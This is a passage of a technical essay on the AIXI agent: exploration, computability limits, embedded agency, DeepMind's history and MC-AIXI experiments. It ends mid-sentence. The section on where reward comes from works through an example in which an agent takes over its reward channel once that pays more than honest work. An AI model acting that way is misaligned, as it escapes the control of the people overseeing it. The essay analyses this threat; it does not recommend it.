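Several modified agents keep exploring. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for as long as it would normally look ahead, then draws again. The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in every environment in the class it considers. In the up-and-down example, the agent never stops testing, because there is always some chance of drawing an environment whose date has passed since the last test. It can also escape the dogmatic prior. With 99% of the weight on the threatening environment, about one draw in a hundred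 picks a different environment. If the best policy there differs from the dogmatic one, the agent disobeys and learns whether the threat was real.

*Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself, not just its average, to approach zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can achieve this in all computable environments, at least under the usual ways of discounting later rewards. A randomised agent can, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe one that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from exploring. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), simple exploration rules, such as acting at random a fixed share of the time, work only in a much more restricted set of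 environments.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that has no reward and whose only goal is to explore its world as completely as possible. Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal at this task for certain ways of looking ahead. He places it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

However, more exploration can make an agent do worse. Leike and colleagues give the example of a row of levers in which one is known to pay slightly less than 1, one of the others pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which of the others is the best lever. If the known lever pays 0.995 and there are 100 others, an agent that sticks with the known lever for 100 pulls loses 0.5 compared with always pulling the best one. Their randomised agent tries about 50 worthless levers on average before it finds the best one, and so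 loses about 50.

Traps are a more serious problem. An agent that must eventually match the best policy in every environment has to try every dangerous-looking option, since any of them might lead to a large reward. If it falls into a state with no reward and no escape, every action is equally good, so the agent then meets the definition of optimal behavior. Leike and colleagues admit that their result "has to be taken with a grain of salt" for this reason. Their stronger guarantee, that the agent's average reward approaches the best informed policy's, applies only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

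A defender can therefore argue that AIXI is right to stop exploring, because given its beliefs, the expected loss from another experiment exceeds the expected gain. Similarly, we would not call a person unintelligent for declining to taste every mushroom in the forest. This is a good argument if AIXI's beliefs are reasonable. But an agent that stops exploring also stops correcting its prior, which again raises the question of who chose the reference machine.

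For the claim that prediction and planning are enough, the exploration failures are a smaller problem than the choice of prior. Thompson sampling uses the same beliefs as AIXI and changes only how the agent turns them into actions, so it fixes these failures without adding anything beyond prediction and decision making.

### The cost of computing it

AIXI is uncomputable because finding out which programs fit the agent's history requires running them, and some run forever without printing the next symbol. No general method can distinguish these from slow programs.

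Hutter's AIXItl avoids the problem by considering only programs of at most $l$ bits and running each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate, then takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ steps per cycle. If $l$ is 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is a million steps, a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

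Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no design can be computable, simple and almost as general as the ideal agent. He says a predictor has learned a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and prints the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. Since the program is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its output, the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

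A predictor of 10,000 bits therefore fails completely on some sequence with a complexity of about 10,000 bits. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program that generates the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely symbol. Solomonoff's predictor can have a short definition and be completely general only because no program can compute it.

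Lattimore and Hutter apply the same method to agents. For any computable deterministic agent, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the agent would choose. The agent gets no reward, so no computable deterministic agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Legg also proved that we cannot use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some very large $n$, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A short program could search through all proofs until it found this one and then print the predictor. But the predictor's complexity must be at least about $n$, so a short program cannot print it. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that work on very general predictors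 must eventually become mainly experimental.

How much the theorem matters depends on whether these hard-to-predict sequences arise in practice. Legg shows that a sequence that defeats every simple predictor must be very slow to compute. If some program reaches the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all sufficiently large $n$, a single short predictor can learn the sequence. However, that predictor is too slow to be practical, since it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. A fast predictor fails on a sequence that takes hardly longer to compute than the predictor's own guesses. There is no reason to expect that sequence in nature, but an opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce it.

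Legg's theorem rules out a simple general predictor that starts from nothing, but a designer doesn't have to write all the needed complexity by hand. A short learning program can acquire it from a very large amount of data, so that the trained predictor is far more complex than the code that trained it.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's equation places the agent's own computation outside the environment. But a real agent runs on hardware that can overheat, and other agents can study or alter its program. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the theory of agents, use the term *embedded agency* for the problems that arise because a real agent is part of its environment.

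AIXI cannot exactly represent a world that contains it. It considers only computable environments, and none of them can contain AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. It can represent something like its own death, since Leike and Hutter's version of the theory includes environments that stop producing observations. But it has no exact model of its own reasoning as a physical process that its actions might damage or improve.

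Other agents cause a related difficulty. Solomonoff's guarantee and its relatives assume that the true environment has some weight in the agent's prior, however little, which is called a *grain of truth*. If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment. Each agent's environment is then uncomputable, so it has no weight in that agent's prior, as Meulemans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The guarantees no longer apply to either agent. Adding AIXI to the list of possible environments doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans over the longer list is a new agent, and that list may not contain it.

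Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein offered a solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even when the program can consult the same device. A program could create a contradiction by asking the oracle whether it will print 1 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases. If it says "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so 1 and 0 are equally likely and neither answer about which is more likely is wrong.

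This device makes it possible to define a class of environments that includes agents which plan over the same class, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also showed that agents using Thompson sampling learn to play almost as well as possible against one another. Meulemans and colleagues extend AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict, and Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing both the embedding problem and the problem of other universal agents.

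These results show that the gap is not a fundamental contradiction in the theory. But they rely on idealised computation, so they leave open how a limited machine should model a world that contains itself and rivals of similar ability. Legg's theorem suggests that such a machine cannot avoid some errors, since a rival can do the opposite of whatever the machine predicts.

### Where the reward comes from

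AIXI's equation adds up rewards without specifying what earns them. Genewein and colleagues define an environment as dynamics and a reward function, so whoever specifies the environment also specifies the goal. Orseau objects that the rewards must come from some "teacher" who defines the task, and that AIXI is therefore not fully autonomous.

The theory's account of competence doesn't depend on the agent's goal. Leike and Hutter point out that replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns an agent that seeks the lowest reward into one that seeks the highest. The same predictor and planner could cure a disease or spread it, depending on which outcome the teacher rewards.

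Even with a well-meaning teacher, AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, and these reflect the teacher's approval only while the teacher controls the channel. Suppose that honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, and that the agent could instead take over the channel in 20 cycles, with no reward during that time, and then give itself 1 per cycle. With $m$ cycles left, honest work brings a total of $0.6m$ and the takeover brings $m-20$, which is more whenever $m$ is above 50. Better prediction makes this problem worse, since the agent is more likely to notice the option.

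The teacher could make a takeover harder or punish attempts, which would change the figures. A designer could also define the goal without a reward channel, as Orseau did with his knowledge-seeking agent, but that agent pursues knowledge rather than whatever task people might want done. Neither approach provides a way to specify a goal that people would endorse.

A fair reply is that a theory of the ability to achieve goals need not explain where the goals come from. An agent that seized its reward channel might still be able to do every cognitive task that people can do. The missing account of goals therefore only slightly weakens the claim that prediction and planning are enough for AGI, though it matters a great deal to the people such an agent would affect.

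Legg told Patel that a safe system would need a good model of the world, a deep understanding of ethics and reliable reasoning about its options, and that people would have to tell it which values to follow. Patel replied that understanding was not his main worry, because a system could predict the effects of its actions perfectly and still pursue the wrong ones.

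## Did early DeepMind really bet on this?

Legg wrote his doctorate on AIXI under Hutter's supervision and co-founded DeepMind two years later with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. No known founding document states a bet that a good predictor plus planning would be enough, and when the founders described their approach in public, they talked about neuroscience and machine learning. The idea that DeepMind made this bet is a reconstruction from what Legg told Patel in 2023, and it fits what Legg believed better than what the company built.

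### Legg's thesis and early lectures

In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg presented AIXI as Solomonoff's predictor combined with sequential decision theory. He also argued for compression as a test of machine intelligence. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English text, while people, who can use general knowledge to guess what comes next, needed about 1. A compressor can only do extremely well on a huge collection of conversations if it accurately estimates which replies are probable at each point. A machine fails the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by its typed conversation, when it gives a reply that would be improbable for a human. Legg therefore concluded, fourteen years before ChatGPT, that extremely good compression of dialogue implies the ability to pass the test.

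Legg did not think prediction was enough by itself. One test in his survey, the C-Test, consists of puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j, graded by a formal measure of complexity. He objected that an excellent sequence predictor could score very highly and still be unable to handle problems that involve interacting with an environment.

The last chapter of the thesis considers how people might build intelligent machines. One route was to scale AIXI down. Legg listed several attempts, some of them his own, and said that none came close to AIXI's power. His theorem on the limits of prediction had ruled out a simple predictor for all sequences, so he suggested aiming at sequences that a computer can generate within a time limit. He thought the breakthrough might come when somebody discovered "a theoretically elegant and very powerful algorithm" that could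 efficiently predict many kinds of sequences. What was missing, then, was a practical predictor, which is close to what he would say about language models in 2023.

However, Legg discussed two other routes, simulating the brain and artificially evolving an intelligence, and he gave the brain far more space than AIXI. The neocortex, the part of the brain that handles vision, language and planning, has nearly the same layered structure throughout. When experimenters rewired a newborn ferret's brain so that sound reached the region that normally handles vision, that region learned to process sound. Legg thought such results supported the idea that one learning mechanism accounts for much of the brain's intelligence. Anyone who worked out that mechanism would have a general learner without starting from AIXI. He said it was difficult to estimate how likely any route was to succeed, so in 2008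 he was hardly betting on one of them.

On Halloween 2009, Legg, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, gave a public lecture there. The outline in The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence* covers Solomonoff induction, AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI, and then whether studying the brain could help in building an AI. According to Wood (2009), *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Legg ended by forecasting that by the early 2020s researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He expected that many groups would then be working on "brain-like AGI architectures".

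This lecture is probably the best evidence for the attribution. A deep belief network is a neural network with many layers that learns the probabilities of its data without labels, so it is a kind of predictor. Together with learning from reward, it gives the forecast roughly the two ingredients that Legg named in 2023. But the forecast was about the whole field and predated DeepMind, and Legg expected the second ingredient to come from neuroscience rather than from AIXI's exhaustive search.

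### What the founders said in 2010

Legg kept up both interests in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. On 7 March, he chaired a session on universal search, a field close to Solomonoff's theory, according to the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release* (2010). Hutter read out a paper by Solomonoff. Three days later, Legg argued in Oxford that what neuroscientists had learned about the brain's architecture "provides useful design insights" for AGI, according to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010).

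Hassabis came to the subject through game design and neuroscience. He was a chess prodigy who became a game designer, and according to Millicosm's *Book Review*, writing rules for the characters in his games convinced him that hand-written rules would never lead to powerful AI. He then earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms but not the details of how neurons carry them out.

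In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospects for advanced AI. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on universal measures of intelligence. According to Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), he had turned his theoretical measure into an automatic test and was using it to run MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of AIXI, through more than 1,000 environments. So within a few months of DeepMind's founding, Legg was still working with a form of AIXI, but as something to measure, while Hassabis was presenting an approach to building AGI.

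The closest thing to a founding statement came four years later, in the abstract of a talk to students. Legg (2014), in *From academia to industry*, wrote that the three founders' vision was to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience to create artificial agents with general intelligence. He did not mention compression, Solomonoff or AIXI. His wording is almost the same as Hassabis's title from 2010, which makes it less likely that he was simplifying for his audience or describing the company as it had turned out.

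A defender of the attribution could be right that "machine learning" covers sequence prediction, and that the brain's own algorithm may turn out to be a compressor with a planner attached. But by that reasoning, every company that trained neural networks to act made the same bet, so we would learn nothing about DeepMind in particular from the attribution.

"Bet" may also be the wrong word for Legg's attitude. Before DeepMind, in a dispute over how to develop AGI safely, he argued for a parent organisation that would back several teams with different ideas and drop the ones that made no progress.

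### The people DeepMind hired

Another argument for the attribution is that DeepMind recruited heavily from Hutter's circle. In his thesis, Legg thanked Daan Wierstra, Tom Schaul, Alex Graves and Laurent Orseau, who all later worked at DeepMind. Jan Leike and Tor Lattimore, doctoral students of Hutter's whose theorems about AIXI appeared in the previous section, also worked there. David Silver, who became one of the company's leading researchers, co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper. Hutter himself joined in 2019.

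Some of these people did pursue almost exactly this combination of compression and decision making inside the company. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness presented a method called "Compress and Control" in Oxford. Oxford Talks' *Compress and Control* describes how the method uses ordinary compression methods, including the Lempel-Ziv family to which gzip belongs, as the basis for reinforcement learning, with results on Atari games. A compressor works on any string of bits, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of the data matter.

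It was one project among many, and the hiring is weaker evidence than it looks. Hutter arrived nine years after the founding, so his hiring doesn't show what the founders had in mind. Graves was an expert on neural networks, which is reason enough to hire him. Legg listed the early team's backgrounds as systems neuroscience, deep learning, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics, and only the last has a particular connection to Solomonoff.

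### The Atari agent

DeepMind's first famous result was an agent that learned to play Atari video games. Ioannis Antonoglou, a founding engineer, gave two reasons for starting with games in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. Hassabis came from the games industry, and Legg's thesis had defined the goal as a system that could learn to do any task. Games offered many different tasks in a controlled setting, each with a score. Using them looks like a practical version of Legg's measure of intelligence. It is probably the clearest influence his theory had on the early company, but a measure of intelligence doesn't specify how the agent should work inside.

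The 2013 version learned seven games and the 2015 version 49, with the same design and settings for every game but separate training on each. The agent received the pixels of the last few screens and the score. A neural network turned the pixels into one number for each possible joystick action, $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future score after taking action $a$ on screen $s$, with later points counting for slightly less. The agent usually took the action with the highest number and occasionally took a random one in order to explore. After each action, it adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to

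$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the number of points just gained, $s'$ is the next screen and $\gamma$ is a discount, such as 0.99. Suppose the network estimates that moving the paddle left in Breakout is worth 5 points. The ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the best action on the next screen is also worth an estimated 5. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$, so the estimate for moving left goes up a little. Over millions of such steps, information about later points spreads back to the actions that led to them.

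The design also drew on neuroscience. The agent stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from it. DeepMind's researchers compared this to how the hippocampus replays recent events.

Neither half of the two-part view is present here in its usual form. The network predicts score, not what the next screen will look like, so it could not compress a recording of the game. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted score and does not plan. Researchers call this *model-free* reinforcement learning, because the agent has no model of its environment to plan with.

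In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. Random play almost never gets that far, so the agent had no score to learn from, and the 2015 version scored zero. A sequence predictor would still have learned from every frame how ladders and skulls behave, but it would also have used computation to predict details that never affect the score.

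David Silver helped build MC-AIXI, which has both a predictor and a planner, and then worked on an Atari agent that has neither. At the time, deep networks could learn to estimate scores from pixels, but predicting whole screens well enough to plan with them was much harder, so the agent's success does not show that he or anyone else had rejected the theory. DeepMind returned to planning in 2016 with AlphaGo, its Go-playing system, although the rules of Go supplied the model.

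Antonoglou recalled that during the work on AlphaGo the team had "the conviction that deep reinforcement learning is the answer". If early DeepMind made a single technical bet, "deep reinforcement learning" describes it better than "compression and sequential decision making".

### Reward as the only ingredient

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four reinforcement learning researchers, most of them at DeepMind, turned that conviction into a general hypothesis. It proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. An agent that learns by trial and error to get more reward could therefore acquire perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities because they help it do so. Silver and colleagues suggested that a powerful enough agent of this kind could be a solution to AGI.

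They were arguing against the view that each ability needs its own objective. McGill University course slides on the paper give next-word prediction as an example of such an objective for language. On this hypothesis, language-model training is a specialised technique, and prediction in general is one more ability that reward will produce. The slides also mention a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Such a robot would do better if it could tell from the conversation that eight people were coming to dinner. It would learn to predict the number of guests because the mess they make affects its reward, but it would have no reason to predict what they will say about the weather.

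For an ideal agent, the two views hardly differ. AIXI also maximises reward, and Legg and Hutter had already argued that an agent with the highest expected reward must have whatever abilities help it get that reward. The views differ on how to train a system that people can build. The two-part view is to train a predictor on all available data, most of which comes with no reward, and then add planning. On the reward view, the agent learns to predict as a by-product of learning to act.

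The objection to relying on reward is that it carries so little information, as in Hutter's example of learning chess from rewards alone. A language model, by contrast, gets a score for its prediction of every token. The counterargument is that a system with limited capacity can use reward to learn what is worth predicting. Antonoglou said DeepMind designed MuZero, a later game-playing system that learns its own model, to predict only what mattered for planning, because the networks of the time were too small to model everything.

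In early 2022, DeepMind's own researchers disagreed about the hypothesis, and the company had no agreed approach to building AGI. According to TNW's *DeepMind* (2022), Raia Hadsell, the company's director of robotics, said it would be hard to design a reward powerful enough to lead to AGI. Legg suspected that reinforcement learning might have to be combined with learning algorithms. TNW does not specify which ones, so his remark is compatible with sequence prediction but doesn't show that he favored it. Even Doina Precup, one of the paper's co-authors, said it was "not clear at all" that reward would be the only technique to contribute, and she described the paper as a hypothesis to test alongside other methods.

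### Who pursued prediction at scale

OpenAI invested more in large-scale text prediction than any other laboratory. It released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both were trained to predict the next token and had similar designs, but GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Anyone who thought that a superb sequence predictor was most of the way to AGI would have wanted to run this experiment.

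Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with his rivals. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". In the reviewer's own judgment, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. (Scaling laws describe how a model's log loss falls, quite predictably, as its size, data and computing power grow.) The date is a little harsh, since OpenAI's researchers published their well-known paper on scaling laws only in January 2020.

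DeepMind knew that scale helped. According to Antonoglou's account for Sequoia Capital, early versions of AlphaGo ran on 1,200 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and the most effective fix for its blind spots was a bigger network with more data and better algorithms. In 2022 the company's Chinchilla models became a standard reference on how much data a language model of a given size needs. But DeepMind seems to have underrated the value of scaling up text prediction. Millicosm similarly argues that Google and DeepMind both built language models, but neither made them central to its strategy as OpenAI did.

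OpenAI didn't work only on prediction either. Its researchers also worked on reinforcement learning in games, and Antonoglou notes that a method they developed partly on Atari later helped train ChatGPT from human feedback.

Still, Mallaby's account is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepMind's leaders had bet on compression. People who had made that bet should have seen GPT-2 as a crude early version of the first ingredient and wanted to know how far it would go. Legg may have seen it that way, since his thesis called for an efficient general predictor and argued that compressing dialogue well enough would produce a machine that could pass for human. But he named language models as that predictor in 2023, after OpenAI had shown what they could do.

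## What happened when researchers approximated the ideal agent?

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter, Uther and Silver, 2009) described a version of AIXI that could run on a workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps both parts of the theory, prediction and planning, but needs less computation for each. It predicts with *context-tree weighting*, a method from data compression, and plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all as AIXI would.

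### Predicting with context trees

The agent turns its actions, observations and rewards into bits, and predicts each incoming bit from the ones just before it. A *prediction suffix tree* determines how many earlier bits matter. For example, one tree checks the latest bit and stops there if it was a 1, but also checks the bit before if it was a 0. This tree distinguishes three contexts: histories ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. Each context has its own probability that the next bit is a 1, which the agent learns by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a context, the estimate is

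$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$$

This gives 1/2 before any data and 7/8 after three ones and no zeros.

Because the best tree for an environment isn't known in advance, the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, much as Solomonoff's predictor averages over programs. A tree whose shape takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. With a maximum depth of three, the tree above takes five bits, so its weight is 1/32.

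There are 26 trees of depth three or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. The experiments used depths of 32 to 96, far too many trees to go through one by one. Context-tree weighting computes the exact average anyway, by keeping a single tree of maximum depth and calculating at each node

$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{counts}} + \tfrac12 P_{\text{left}} \times P_{\text{right}}$$

$P_{\text{counts}}$ is the probability of the bits seen at the node, estimated from the node's own counts. The product is the probability of those bits after splitting them into two groups according to one more earlier bit. The time per prediction grows with the depth of the tree, not with the number of trees in the average.

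Suppose the maximum depth is one and the agent sees 0, 1, 0, 1 after an initial 1. One tree uses no context and assigns this sequence a probability of 3/128. The other uses the previous bit as context and assigns it 9/64, six times as much. The trees started with equal weights, so the second now has 6/7 of the total weight, and the weighted average of their predictions gives a probability of about 0.79 that the next bit is 0.

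The agent's own actions are part of the context for its predictions, but it doesn't predict the actions themselves. This lets it predict what would follow from an action it hasn't taken, as planning requires.

Veness and colleagues proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if the environment's response depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, its rules never change and the trees are deep enough. This result is much narrower than Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source, but it applies to a predictor that someone can run.

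### Planning by sampling

Tic-tac-toe has nine actions and 19,683 possible boards to observe, so looking nine moves ahead as AIXI does would mean examining about $10^{47}$ branches. Monte Carlo tree search instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures. In each one, the agent picks an action, draws a response from its predictor and repeats. When it reaches a situation the search hasn't visited, it plays random moves up to the planning limit. It then uses the total reward to update the running average for every action along the way.

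The search spends most of its simulations on promising actions by choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where $T$ is the number of simulations that have reached this point, $T_a$ is the number that tried action $a$, and the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After 100 simulations, an action tried 90 times with an average of 0.6 scores 0.83 (taking $C = 1$). One tried 10 times with an average of 0.5 scores 1.18, so the search tries that one next.

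During a simulation, the agent updates its history with the imagined responses, so its search can account for what it would learn from an experiment. In principle, it therefore explores for the same reason as AIXI. But in these tests it looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which is often too short for an experiment's benefits to appear. Veness and colleagues had to add random actions during training, which AIXI doesn't need. In tic-tac-toe, about 61% of the training moves were still random after 500,000 cycles.

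### From small mazes to Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems with known best strategies, and it came close to the best possible reward on all of them. They measured the rewards below with random exploration switched off. The "simpler planner" uses the same predictor and number of simulations, but instead of building a search tree, it tries each possible first action and follows it with random moves.

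| Test | Reward per cycle | With simpler planner | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
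| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

Some of the best strategies are subtle. The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best plan is to keep playing scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, so the agent gains an average of one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per round.

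Kuhn poker uses three cards. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, against which the second player can win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average. The agent reached roughly this level without being told the rules, but it needed five million cycles.

In the tiger problem, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens for the tiger, and what it hears is right 85% of the time. It loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other, so it should listen more than once before choosing. In the extended version, the gold is worth 30 points, but the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting and can only open a door after standing up. The simpler planner gives standing up a very low value because it assumes random moves afterward, and these often open the tiger's door. Its score of −0.97 is close to what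 it would get by sitting and listening forever.

This was the only test where tree search made a large difference. Veness and colleagues thought their modest test problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore better evidence for the predictor than for the planner.

Two rival learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, never did better than MC-AIXI-CTW. U-Tree uses statistical tests to decide which parts of its history to remember, and these tests became so slow that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days of training. Active-LZ is a more interesting comparison because it also combines a compression method with planning, and in theory it eventually becomes optimal in the same sort of environment. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reported that an earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW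 reached the best score at rock-paper-scissors within a million cycles, while Active-LZ had still not reached it after 100 million. So two agents can share the two-part design and have similar guarantees, but still learn at very different speeds.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It received 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food and ghosts, while the game had around $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, but the agent's score rose with more experience and more search.

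The agent used the same algorithm on every problem, which is some evidence of generality. However, Veness and colleagues chose the tree depth, planning distance and exploration schedule separately for each problem, so some of the knowledge about what mattered in each environment came from the researchers.

### What the trees could not represent

Veness and colleagues named the restricted class of models as one of the agent's two main limitations, and said it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. (The other was that working out the best way to explore takes too much computation.)

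In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 26 bits to record, so a tree of depth 96 covers fewer than four cycles. What the agent saw five moves ago has no direct effect on its predictions. This may explain the agent's trouble in long corridors, where the last few cycles all look alike. An Atari screen of 160 by 210 pixels takes 235,200 bits at seven bits per pixel, so the same tree would cover fewer than 14 pixels.

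Making the trees deeper doesn't solve the problem, because each context needs its own counts. An agent that has learned what happens when a ghost approaches from the left has learned nothing about one approaching from the right, unless the two situations share the recent bits that the tree uses. A context tree can't represent the similarity that people see between these cases, so the agent needs experience of each.

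Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the most recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history. A designer could include "Have I eaten a power pill in the last 20 moves?", and the tree could use the answer no matter how many bits had arrived since. The averaging method still works with such questions. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) develops a related idea, in which the agent groups histories by logical properties and ignores their other details.

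This makes a much larger class of environments learnable, but only if the agent has the right questions. If people write them, they supply structured knowledge that AIXI would have found by itself. By the standard set at the start, this counts against the practical claim, because builders have to add something that more training would not have produced. If the agent has to find the questions itself, it faces another enormous search.

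### Estimating value without simulating

At DeepMind, Veness, Hutter and three colleagues found a way to use a compressor on Atari games without simulating the future. Their method, *Compress and Control*, estimates the total reward that will follow an action over a fixed period, about five seconds of play in these experiments.

The agent groups past screens by the action it took and the total reward that followed. Each group has its own compressor. When a new screen appears, the agent checks how many extra bits each compressor uses to encode it. If a compressor uses few extra bits, the new screen resembles the screens in that group, so a similar reward will probably follow.

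Suppose that in Pong, after moving up, the agent has won the next point as often as it has lost it. The new screen takes 100 bits with the compressor for the winning screens and 103 with the one for the losing screens. Three bits correspond to a factor of eight, so the estimated chance of winning the point is 8/9 and the value of moving up is $8/9 - 1/9 \approx 0.78$. If the figures for moving down are 102 and 101 bits, its value is −0.33, and the agent moves up. In general, the estimate is

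$$Q(s,a) = \sum_z z\,\frac{P(s \mid z,a)\,P(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} P(s \mid z',a)\,P(z' \mid a)}$$

where $s$ is the screen, $a$ the action and $z$ a possible total reward.

The results in Pong depended heavily on the compressor. Scores range from −21 to 21. The method averaged −0.09 with Lempel-Ziv, 3.29 with a model that counts how often small patches of the screen occur, and −17.87 with a model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours, although the researchers expected more training to help the last model. With SkipCTS, a more sophisticated relative of context-tree weighting adapted to Atari screens, the method learned a nearly optimal policy and also produced competitive results in Freeway and Q*bert.

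The researchers then used SkipCTS to simulate future screens for a tree-search planner. The best of these agents never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in the other two games, despite using far more computation. The same compressor was therefore good enough for estimating value but not for planning.

A likely reason is that errors build up when each simulated screen depends on the previous one. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the ball at each step, it will still be tracking the ball after 80 steps in only 45% of simulations. *Compress and Control* avoids this by comparing the current screen directly with real screens whose outcomes are known. The researchers warned against drawing general conclusions from the comparison, but it shows that adding search to a decent predictor isn't always the easy final step that Legg described.

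The method needs a compressor for every combination of action and total reward, which is manageable when the only rewards are a few whole numbers. If later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the period. The proof that the estimates converge also assumes a fixed policy, but an agent's policy keeps changing as it learns to play.

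### Predicting one's own actions

In the original MC-AIXI-CTW work, Veness and colleagues ran a small experiment with another shortcut. They trained a context tree to predict the planner's actions, then used its predictions instead of the random moves at the end of each simulation. This improved the agent's performance in the cheese maze, and other tests showed similar behaviour.

Elliot Catt and colleagues took self-prediction much further in 2023 with an agent called Self-AIXI. It has one weighted average over possible environments, called $\xi$, and another over possible policies, called $\zeta$, which predicts its own future actions. For each action available now, it calculates the reward it can expect if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will:

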